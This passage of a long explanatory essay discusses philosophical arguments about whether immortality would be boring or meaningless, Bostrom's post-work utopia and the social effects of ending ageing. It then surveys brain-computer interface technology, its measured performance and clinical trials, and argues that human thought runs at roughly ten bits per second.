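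John Martin Fischer has been answering this argument since 1994. He accepts that some pleasures run out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never want to climb it again. But food, music, sex and friendship are repeatable, and Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises Fischer's view that they could stay enjoyable forever if people spaced them out sensibly.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, suggest that pessimists imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. But people keep writing new books. Someone who read two novels a week for 1,000 years would read about 104,000, and publishers release more than that every few years.

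Shelly Kagan's version of the worry is harder to answer. He grants that there would always be another painting or maths problem, but thinks that after a million of them a new one would no longer feel new. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that Kagan treats art as a source of information, which people can use up. Nobody says that she has had many friends and so has nothing more to get out of friendship. The reply is convincing about friendship, but less so about maths. Williams, however, claimed that everyone would become bored. His main evidence is a fictional woman, and some people still seem to find almost everything interesting at 90.

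His point about changing character is weaker than it looks, because a girl of 15 has good reason to want to reach 50, however much she will change. She might reasonably care less about who she would be in 900 years. That would be a reason to discount distant years when deciding how much risk to take for them, as in one row of the earlier table, but not a reason to think those years would be bad.

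Gorman defends a more modest version of Williams's conclusion, arguing that a few people with unusual psychology might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This would be a strong argument if the choice to live forever were irreversible.

### Having to live forever and being free to stop

Elina could stop taking the elixir, and the treatments that longevity researchers hope for would leave people at least as free to stop. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of immortality. In the first, a person cannot die even if she wants to. In the second, she doesn't age but can still die by accident or murder. In the third, she dies only if she chooses to.

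Samuel Scheffler's argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) has dominated the recent debate. He argues that an immortal life would leave us without much of what makes us value things, for three reasons. We understand a life as a series of stages, and what counts as an achievement depends on the stage. Ideas such as danger, loss and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. And we have to decide what matters most because we don't have time for everything. The abstract of his lecture *Fear, Death, and Confidence* adds that it is still reasonable to fear death, even though on his view we need it.

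But Scheffler assumes in a footnote that a person either dies or "necessarily lives forever", with no risk of death at any time. *Bergson, Heidegger, and the Temporality of Immortality* (Oskam and Buben, 2026) calls this assumption unwarranted and argues that Scheffler is wrong even about people who can't die. Such people would still have deadlines. An immortal who wanted to be the world's hot-dog-eating champion, for example, would have to win before the contests ended. They would also have plenty to lose. An immortal who drove away someone he loved might regret it forever, while a mortal's regrets end when he dies.

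This reply works well for loss but less well for urgency, since someone who could never die might put off most of her plans for a century. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think that problem arises only for people who can't die at all. They cite Steven Austad's estimate that someone immune to ageing and disease would live 5,775 years on average before a fatal accident. Such a person could still die tomorrow, and her child would still be seven for only a year. People today live far longer than their ancestors did 150 years ago, and they haven't lost the will to get things done.

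Danaher discusses Scheffler's own objection to Williams in another essay for IEET. If people run out of categorical desires, it is because their lives are very long, whether or not those lives would ever have ended. So Williams's argument does apply to a treatment for ageing. The best answer is that a bored person could stop the treatment. Fischer prefers radical life extension to true immortality for this reason, according to the podcast *We Should Want Immortality* (2024).

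The freedom to stop living also creates problems. Today nobody has to justify still being alive at 80. The philosopher David Velleman has argued, in the debate about assisted dying, that giving people the option to die can force them to explain why they haven't taken it. If nobody aged, a woman of 600 might feel that pressure from relatives who want to inherit her house. Depression can also convince people that they will never enjoy anything again, though most recover, and a longer life allows more time for such episodes. A society without ageing would therefore need good psychiatric care and strong safeguards. Even so, these problems seem much smaller than everyone dying.

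### When nobody's effort is needed

Many of the projects that Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think could fill an endless life are problems to solve. They list cancer, heart disease, malaria and a dozen others, and doubt that people would ever run out of such problems. A superintelligence might cure them all, which would remove some of the best reasons for wanting the long life that comes with plenty.

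In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if everything went well. He considers a post-work world, in which machines do all the jobs but people still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn French. He also considers a post-instrumental world, in which human effort has no practical use. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit French into her brain. In his review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and the loss of every other practical use for effort "deep redundancy".

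Bostrom considers shallow redundancy fairly easy to deal with. He wants culture and schools to teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* cites aristocrats, monks, athletes and the retired as people who already live somewhat like this. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, says a common reply is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities.

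History is less reassuring about the transition. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed didn't use their free time to read, and loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years. These people were poor and wanted their jobs back, so their experience is a bad guide to life on a high income among neighbours who don't work either. But it shows that free time alone doesn't produce a leisure culture. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who was brought up to value hard work and achievement, writes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that the prospect of losing work fills him with dread.

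Bostrom offers what he calls "five rings of defence" against deep redundancy. The first is pleasure, which technology could make far more intense. The second is the quality of experience, since enhanced minds might appreciate beauty or quantum physics in ways ours can't. The third is activities people do for their own sake, and the fourth is artificial purpose, which means taking on a goal to have something to strive for. The fifth is entanglement with other people and their traditions, as when someone makes a gift by hand because a bought one wouldn't mean the same.

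Artificial purpose already works for millions of people, even if it sounds hollow. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play because they want to win by their own efforts. Artificial purpose works less well for someone who wants to cure malaria. She wants the disease gone, and a game can't replace that purpose once a machine has eliminated the disease.

People might stay curious longer if they rationed what they learned. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives should avoid learning all the answers at once. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity," he says, comparing an unsolved mystery to a rare bottle of champagne worth saving for a special occasion.

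### Raising a child when a machine would do it better

Suppose Daniel has a six-year-old daughter, Rosa. In a post-work world he has more time for her, and she still needs him to feed her, teach her to read and comfort her at night. In a post-instrumental world a machine does all of this better. It detects a fever sooner than he can, and it never loses its temper. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* imagines a nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways". In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's conclusion that parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did the job themselves.

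Whether Daniel should step aside depends on what he is trying to achieve. If he reads to Rosa only to teach her to read, the machine should do it. But Rosa may also want her father to be the one reading, and no machine can give her that without deceiving her. Bostrom acknowledged to Bi that replacing a parent with a robot would lose something of value even if nobody could tell them apart, at least for people who care about truth in their relationships.

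So a machine could be better at every task of parenting without being a better parent for Rosa. This defence justifies a clumsy bedtime story, but it wouldn't justify Daniel treating her pneumonia himself. It would also weaken if Rosa grew up with the machine and came to love it more, because Daniel's time with her might then do her little good. Even if she adored him, she could manage without him, so he would have lost something that many parents value.

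Bostrom's critics mostly object to what he leaves open. Hammerton finds the book optimistic and often persuasive, but says it never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure. He cites Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must actually produce something good, which implies that people whose efforts are redundant would lack meaning. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but thinks Bostrom doesn't properly defend it against rival theories.

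Others reject the premise. Chace expects every solved problem to reveal new ones, as has happened so far. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of far more capable machines for long. He adds that Bostrom's imagined people share the tastes of present-day Western academics, and that Bostrom's book has little to offer someone who wants honour, conquest or countless descendants. Hanson is probably right that future values will be strange, but people today have to decide whether to build this world, and they can only judge it by their own values.

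### Undying rulers, old ideas and crowding

A long life could be good for each person and bad for everyone together. In *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Cave and Fischer debate the value of immortality for both individuals and society. Cave, who argues against it, counts overpopulation and social injustice among its drawbacks. According to Baltazar Martinez (2023) in *To live or to die?*, the astronomer Martin Rees asks in his foreword whether the wealthy would become a privileged, long-lived "caste".

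The worst case is a dictator who never dies of old age. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. How much longer such men would rule depends on how secure they are. Suppose a dictator is 70, with the 1 in 62 yearly risk of death from the earlier Gompertz example. If his rivals have a 10% chance of overthrowing him each year, he can expect to rule for another seven or eight years, and stopping his ageing raises that only to about ten. If they have a 0.5% chance, it raises his expected rule from about 17 years to 167. **Ending ageing would help the most secure tyrants most.**

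Death does not reliably end tyranny, though. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime nearly always survived.

There is better evidence that deaths make room for new ideas. Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to become influential. Presumably some of them had been reluctant to challenge a star. A university could get much of the same effect by limiting how long anyone runs a laboratory or decides who gets grants.

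Population depends mostly on births. If nobody died and each couple had *c* children, with *c* below 2, a population of *N* would eventually level off at no more than

*N* / (1 − *c*/2)

If people no longer died of old age and each couple had one child, today's population of eight billion would never exceed 16 billion. With 1.5 children per couple, the ceiling would be 32 billion. With two or more, there would be no ceiling, though occasional fatal accidents would slow the growth. These figures assume that couples don't start a second family later in life. People who stayed young for centuries might want another child every hundred years. Governments would then have to choose between crowding and limits on births. With few births, there would also be hardly any children, which many people would consider a loss in itself.

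The usual reply to all three worries is that they are problems of institutions, and that term limits or birth policy would be kinder than letting everyone die. This is ethically right. If people already lived for 1,000 years, nobody would propose killing them all at 80 to remove a few dictators and professors who resist new ideas. But institutions are hardest to reform when the people in charge benefit from leaving them alone. China removed its presidential term limits in 2018, when Xi was 64. Limits on time in power would be much easier to introduce before a treatment for ageing arrived.

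### Do people want much longer lives?

In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. A majority, 56%, said no and 38% said yes, but 68% thought most other people would want the treatments. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Some of the reluctance was about society, since 51% thought the treatments would be bad for it and two-thirds agreed that longer lives would strain natural resources.

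In a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans by Yoni Donner and colleagues, about three-quarters wanted to live to 120 or longer if they were guaranteed good health, compared with fewer than six in ten without the guarantee. According to Baltazar Martinez, Fischer's own wish to go on living depends on a similar condition, and on having a decent environment. Many people who don't want to live to 120 are probably imagining 40 extra years of frailty, which a treatment that stopped ageing would prevent.

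Living forever is less popular. Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey (2021) surveyed about 900 American adults. A third said they would take a treatment that let them live forever, 42% said they wouldn't, and a quarter weren't sure.

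## How brain-computer interfaces work, and what they have achieved

Musk and Altman hope that brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) will help people keep up with a superintelligence, which a long life alone would not do. So far, nearly everyone who has received an implanted BCI has been severely paralysed or unable to speak. The devices can help them because the part of the brain that controls movement usually stays active after the body stops responding to it.

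### From a firing neuron to a moving cursor

When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane reverses for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can pick up this pulse, called a spike. From further away, the spikes of many cells blur together.

Suppose a paralysed woman tries to move her hand to the right, and a neuron in her motor cortex (the strip of brain that controls movement) fires 40 times a second. When she tries to move it left, the same neuron fires ten times a second. Other neurons favour other directions. A simple decoder counts each neuron's spikes over a few hundredths of a second and calculates

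horizontal speed = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r*₁ is how far the first neuron's firing rate is above or below its average, and *w*₁ is a weight that reflects how much more that neuron fires when she tries to move right than when she tries to move left. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, researchers ask her to try to follow a target on a screen, and the software calculates the weights that best reproduce the target's movement.

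The weights go out of date because electrodes shift and some cells stop firing. Many users therefore have to recalibrate the decoder each day, which the neurologist Daniel Rubin compares to tuning a musical instrument. Neural networks have reduced this problem. In October 2026, Neuralink said that training on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings had kept its decoders working for weeks without recalibration.

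Decoding speech takes another step. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound the user is trying to make. A language model then looks for the likeliest sentence, using the rule

P(words | recording) ∝ P(recording | words) × P(words)

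The brain signal determines the first factor on the right, and the language model determines the second. If the recording fits "pear" and "bear" equally well, but the sentence began with "I ate a", the system chooses "pear". So part of the text on the screen comes from patterns in English and not from the user's brain. This helps with ordinary sentences, but it can also produce fluent errors that make no sense. One sentence that the user marked as wrong contained a request for "the premium waters for the anna doll".

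### Sending signals into the brain

Electrodes can also pass a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. In the area that handles touch, this can feel like pressure on a finger, and some BCIs use it to give people sensation from a robotic hand. In the visual cortex, the current makes the person see a spot of light.

Some kinds of stimulation are old and successful. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve. They work because the nerve's fibres are arranged by pitch, so engineers know roughly which electrode will produce which tone. Deep brain stimulation relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, but its regular pulses don't convey information to the brain.

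It is much harder to send something as complicated as a sentence or an idea into the brain. A recording electrode can pick out a single cell, but a pulse of current activates many nearby cells, along with fibres passing through the area. Researchers can train a decoder on examples because they know what they asked the user to say. But nobody knows which pattern of firing would give someone the meaning of a French verb, and the pattern probably differs from person to person. Mistakes in stimulation are also more serious than mistakes in decoding. A user can delete a wrong word, but too much current can damage tissue or cause a seizure.

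Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, shows how early this work is. The FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation in 2024, which speeds up review but isn't approval. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* still lists the human trial as upcoming, and describes a first implant in a blind cat called Kaya. Musk expects the first version to give people vision comparable to early Atari graphics, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That is roughly consistent with 1,024 electrodes each producing a separate spot of light, which would give a picture 32 dots wide and 32 high.

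The results closest to improving thought come from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated 25 such patients when their brain activity suggested that they were about to forget a word, and their recall improved by about 15%. The stimulation helped the patients' brains store words they had seen on a screen, but didn't put any words into their memory directly.

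### Getting close to the neurons

Designers have to choose between detail and coverage. Sensors next to a neuron can detect single spikes, but they need surgery and cover very little of the brain. Sensors further away are safer and can cover more, but they can't distinguish individual cells.

| Design | Surgery | Coverage | Signal | Tested in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah arrays (university trials) | Open skull, needles in the brain | Patches a few millimetres wide | Single cells | Since 2004 |
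| Neuralink N1 | Open skull, threads in the brain | 1,024 electrodes in a small area | Single cells | Over 30 people |
| Paradromics Connexus | Open skull, electrodes in the brain | A small area | Single cells | Briefly in 2025, during other surgery |
| Surface arrays | Open skull, brain not pierced | Up to several centimetres | Many cells added together | Several small trials |
| Synchron Stentrode | Catheter through a vein | 16 electrodes in one vein | Many cells, blurred | Ten people in two trials |
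| Aleph ultrasound | None | Potentially most of the brain | Blood flow | Images of vessels, no decoding |
| Subsense nanoparticles | None | Chosen areas | Magnetic particles near neurons | No, only mice |

The Utah array is a small grid of stiff needles, whereas Neuralink uses flexible threads thinner than a hair. The threads are so delicate that the company built a robot to insert them (Fortune, 2024). The rest of the device is the size of a coin, sits in the skull and sends its data wirelessly. In June 2026, for the first time in its human trials, Neuralink inserted the threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. This could make the operation simpler, because surgeons would not have to cut the membrane open.

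Surface arrays lie on top of the brain and measure the combined firing of many cells, so losing a few cells matters less. They should also disturb less tissue, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*. Many people in BCI trials have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes one person with ALS who used an implanted BCI independently at home for about seven years.

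Synchron's device, a metal mesh tube with 16 electrodes, can be implanted without opening the skull. Doctors push it through the blood vessels to a large vein beside the motor cortex, and a wire connects it to a receiver under the collarbone. In the first human trial, four paralysed people had no serious adverse events from the device in 12 months, and software could distinguish five to seven attempted movements, according to *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing*. That was enough for email and banking when an eye tracker moved the pointer, but the signal is very limited. Someone who could choose between six movements once every two seconds without error would convey about 1.3 bits per second.

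### Reading the brain without electrodes

Even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, according to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). That is a high estimate, because each electrode would have to record about 860 neurons. If each recorded only one or two, the share would be closer to a millionth of a per cent. Such a small sample is enough to control a cursor, because many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same movement, but it would probably not be enough to follow a train of thought spread across the brain.

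The startup Aleph wants to use ultrasound instead. Active neurons draw in more blood, and blood cells scatter sound waves, so a scanner could in principle map activity in a million places. In June 2026 the company published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Staff first infused tiny gas bubbles into the person's blood for four minutes, because bubbles reflect sound much more strongly than blood cells. Aleph hasn't yet shown that it can detect brain activity this way without bubbles, let alone decode it.

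Another disadvantage of ultrasound for communication is that blood flow takes seconds to respond when neurons fire, while speech sounds change several times a second. Each place on the map would also contain thousands of neurons. Ultrasound may therefore be better at showing what someone is looking at or intends to do than at transcribing a sentence.

Investors are interested anyway. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was investing in Merge Labs, whose mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". The company's founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Sam Altman. Altman took part in a personal capacity, but he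 is also OpenAI's chief executive.

Merge says it will combine biology, devices and AI, and has talked of using molecules in place of electrodes. Norman, Shapiro and their colleagues have already decoded monkeys' intended movements from ultrasound images of blood flow in the brain, though they had to remove part of the skull. Shapiro's laboratory has also long worked on gas-filled proteins that reflect ultrasound. If neurons produced a protein that changed whenever they fired, a scanner could track their activity more directly than by imaging blood flow. This would first require delivering the gene for that protein into a healthy person's brain cells.

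Subsense, the startup that Kurzweil advises, plans to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic fields. A cap with coils would then use the particles to record from neurons or stimulate them. Oreskovic saw only a non-working mock-up of the cap.

### Cursor control, and what happened to the first patient

Researchers often measure cursor control with a grid of squares, in which the user has to click on whichever one lights up. The usual formula for the information rate is

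bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 30 by 30, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so ten bits per second means roughly one correct click every second.

In a 2017 university study, three people with paralysis reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North reports that several Neuralink participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse, and that one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second.

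This is remarkable for people who can't move their hands. It doesn't show that an implant is better than a mouse, because it compares one person's best score, 11.32, with an ordinary range of 8 to 10. A practised gamer with a mouse would probably also beat that range.

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, shows how little the number of electrodes can matter. In the weeks after his operation in January 2024, his brain moved more than the company had expected, and as many as 870 of the 1,024 electrodes came out of place. His control of the cursor got worse. Another operation seemed too risky, so engineers rewrote the software to make better use of the signals that remained. By July he had set a new personal record of 9.51 bits per second with about 15% of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. **He lost most of his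 interface bandwidth and still increased his information rate.**

Musk said in August 2024 that about 400 electrodes were working in Neuralink's second patient. He predicted data rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and "maybe" a megabit per second within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*). Neuralink's record data rate rose by 19% between July 2024 and October 2026, and would have to rise another 88,000-fold to reach a megabit per second by August 2029. The record is now close to the limit of about ten bits per second that some researchers think applies to human behaviour in general.

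Paradromics advertises a much higher figure, more than 200 bits per second, which it measured in sheep. In *Think Fast*, the company explains that it played sequences of tones to the animals and measured how well its implant could identify each tone from activity in the part of the brain that handles hearing. The result shows that the implant can collect a lot of information quickly, with a delay of only 56 milliseconds. Paradromics says its rate is 10 to 20 times that in human trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, the main university consortium. The comparison is misleading because the human figures measure how fast people can make choices, while the sheep weren't choosing or expressing anything.

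### Typing and speech

Speech and typing have improved even more than cursor control. In 2017 a woman with ALS typed answers to questions at 24.4 correct characters a minute by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, as *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reports. That is about five words a minute. Later systems skipped the cursor and decoded attempted finger movements or speech:

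| Team | What the user tried to do | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | Type with paralysed fingers | 22 | 1.6% |
| Stanford, 2023 | Speak | 62 | 23.8% |
| UC San Francisco, 2023 | Speak | 78 | About 25% |
| UC Davis, 2026 | Speak, in daily life at home | 56 | 0.8–3.5% in tests |
| Neuralink, 2026 | Speak, in the first week of use | 75 | 5.8% |

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people who typed with brain implants. The faster one, who had a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters a minute, almost as fast as people usually type on a phone. He started at 30 to 40, and the decoder's design didn't change, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. So he seems to have become faster partly through practice.

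The UC Davis study by Card and colleagues gives the best evidence that a BCI can change someone's life. The participant, a man in his forties with ALS, has 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls speech. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences, talked to his family and kept a full-time job. Carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up, partly because wires through his skin connected the electrodes to a cart of computers.

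When he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, the system got over 99% of words right in tests. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In daily life, 53% of his sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words, so if errors were independent, a 53% rate of fully correct sentences would mean about one word in 17 was wrong, well above the rate in tests.

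Neuralink's speech result compares well with this, but much less is known about it. The company announced on October 28, 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 5.8% of words wrong. At that error rate, only about 55% of ten-word sentences would be entirely correct if errors were independent. 江流川 points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) that Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 was the peak or the average, or whether the participant was reading out set sentences. The study is due to enrol about six people, and its main aim is to check safety over 12 months, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

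At five letters and a space per word, 75 words a minute is 7.5 characters a second. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, so the participant was conveying roughly 7 or 8 bits per second. (The typing-test convention of five keystrokes per word, including spaces, gives a little over 6.) Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, or about 14 bits per second, which would match ordinary conversation.

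### Inner speech

These systems still require people to try to speak, which can be exhausting. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to imagine saying sentences without moving. Their software decoded the sentences in real time for three participants. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With 125,000 words, which they tried with two of the three, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

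Decoding inner speech worked because imagining a word produces a weaker version of the brain activity that occurs when someone tries to say it. The researchers could also pick up some inner speech they hadn't asked for. When participants silently counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. This raises a privacy problem, but the team showed that a decoder can learn to ignore inner speech, or stay locked until the user imagines a keyword.

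These implants cannot read thoughts in general. When the team asked people to think of, for example, a favourite film quote, most of the decoded text was gibberish. The electrodes were in areas that control speaking, so they could pick up words that someone was silently saying. A half-formed idea or a mental picture may produce little activity there. An implant that let people share ideas before putting them into words would need sensors elsewhere, and probably a decoder that nobody yet knows how to train.

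### Trials, approval and healthy people

The number of people with implants is rising fast from a very low base. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* counted 67 implanted participants across the whole field in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink alone had 12 by September 2025, 21 by January 2026 and over 30 by November.

That month the company said the FDA had allowed it to start LINK, the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company uses to seek approval. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has permission to test the implant, not to sell it. People with ALS may be able to join, but the announcement didn't include the trial's size or length. The FDA has not approved any implanted BCI for people with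 paralysis. China has approved one, for a form of partial paralysis.

LINK should also help address the shortage of research on clinical outcomes, such as whether patients can do more for themselves. Only 17.9% of the 112 studies in a systematic review measured these outcomes (*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*). Most measured how well the decoder worked or how people performed on a set task.

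**No brain implant has yet been shown to make a healthy person more capable.** Neuralink's current and planned trials are all for people with paralysis, severe speech problems or severe loss of vision. A healthy person can talk at about 150 words a minute, twice as fast as Neuralink's speech participant, and can control a cursor with a mouse about as well as Neuralink's best users can with an implant.

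Hardly any healthy people have tried implanted interfaces. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who had spent decades developing BCIs, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, recorded his own brain activity for a few weeks, and then had to have most of the hardware removed because the wound wouldn't close. The engineer Kevin Warwick had more success in 2002 with an array in a nerve in his arm, which let him control a robotic hand. It also gave him a small new ability without electrodes in his brain: while blindfolded, he could feel how far away objects were through signals from an ultrasonic sensor.

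## Whether a faster connection would make people faster

Healthy people can already speak, type and use a mouse, so an implant would make them faster only if these channels are holding back their minds. Musk believes that they are. The fullest version of his argument is in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, which Tim Urban wrote in 2017 after interviewing him. It goes roughly like this:

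1. People already extend their minds with phones and computers.
2. The slowest part of this extended mind is the connection between people and their devices, especially output through fingers and speech.
3. A direct link to the brain could carry information many orders of magnitude faster.
4. A direct link would therefore let people think and act with machines far faster than they do now.

Musk says people are already cyborgs. He calls their devices a "digital tertiary layer" on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and urges, and the cortex, which handles reasoning. He points out that one person with a laptop can out-calculate a skyscraper full of people with calculators. But he says everything that person tells the laptop has to pass through a "tiny straw". He thinks output has even become slower, because people who used to type with ten fingers now type with two thumbs.

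Musk also complains that language loses detail. In Urban's example, someone who has just seen a horror film has a specific impression of it but can only tell a friend that it was creepy or chilling, and the friend has to guess what kind of creepy. Musk compares this to compressing a file and unpacking it badly. He expects two people with implants to be able to exchange the concept itself.

Fortune (2024) reports Musk's worry that an AI would get bored with people who communicate at a few bits per second, which he likened to "talking to a tree". Musk Wiki's *Human–AI symbiosis* quotes a lower figure from him, less than one bit per second averaged over a day, which is about right. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues found that university students spoke around 16,000 words a day. At five characters a word and one bit per character, that is 80,000 bits a day, or 0.9 bits per second. But saying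 16,000 words takes only about 100 minutes. The average is low mainly because people are silent most of the time, and a faster channel wouldn't change that.

The argument also assumes that people think much faster than they can communicate. A graph in Urban's own essay casts doubt on this. It uses data from the neuroscientist Moran Cerf and puts human thinking at 30 bits per second. Speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13, so a perfect link would only a little more than double the rate of communication. When Urban pointed out that people would still think much more slowly than computers, Musk agreed that bandwidth wouldn't solve everything but called it "directionally correct".

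### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), reviews nearly a century of research on how much information people handle per second. It counts only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that includes which key she hits, because it changes the text, but not how hard she hits it or whether she yawns.

An expert typist copies English at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. The calculation is then

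2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Expert typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Most people type more slowly than experts. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister find similar rates for very different activities:

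| Activity | Performance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | One of 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Speaking English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Playing StarCraft at its most intense | 1,000 actions a minute | At most 16.7 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | One of 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
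| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | About half a second each | 30–50 |

The best evidence that fingers aren't the main limit comes from blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In 2023 Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds, and spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he would have spent nearly all the time turning it. **Even an implant that solved the cube the instant he had memorised it would have made him only 2.3 times faster.**

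Writing has a similar limit. In a 1999 study by Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues, computer users copied text at about 33 words a minute but composed their own at 19. So they spent about 1.8 seconds typing each word and another 1.3 seconds thinking. Instant typing would have made these writers at most 2.4 times faster, and it would help a fast typist less.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates could be off by a factor of two, and their Tetris calculation looks wrong. They count 36 possible placements for each piece, or 5.2 bits, and three or four pieces a second. That gives an upper limit of 16 to 21 bits per second, but they report 7.

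Estimates of the information rate of speech depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. The higher figure includes much of the redundancy that lets a listener guess what is coming. But the estimates would have to be off by far more than this to reach the megabit per second that Musk suggested on the Lex Fridman Podcast, which is 20,000 times the highest rate in the table.

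The senses transmit information very quickly. A single cone, one of the cells in the eye that detect colour, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million cones, so one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. People therefore use about one bit in every 100 million that their senses gather. Nobody knows why the brain is so selective, or why it seems able to follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggests that the brain may need its billions of neurons to switch quickly between tasks, as a driver does when she glances from the mirror to the speedometer.

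Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just use a telephone instead. They call the belief that the mind holds much more waiting to get out "the Musk illusion". The illusion arises because a person could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to think them all at once. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the research, says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that neural engineering may never get past this limit.

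### What an implant records and what its user means

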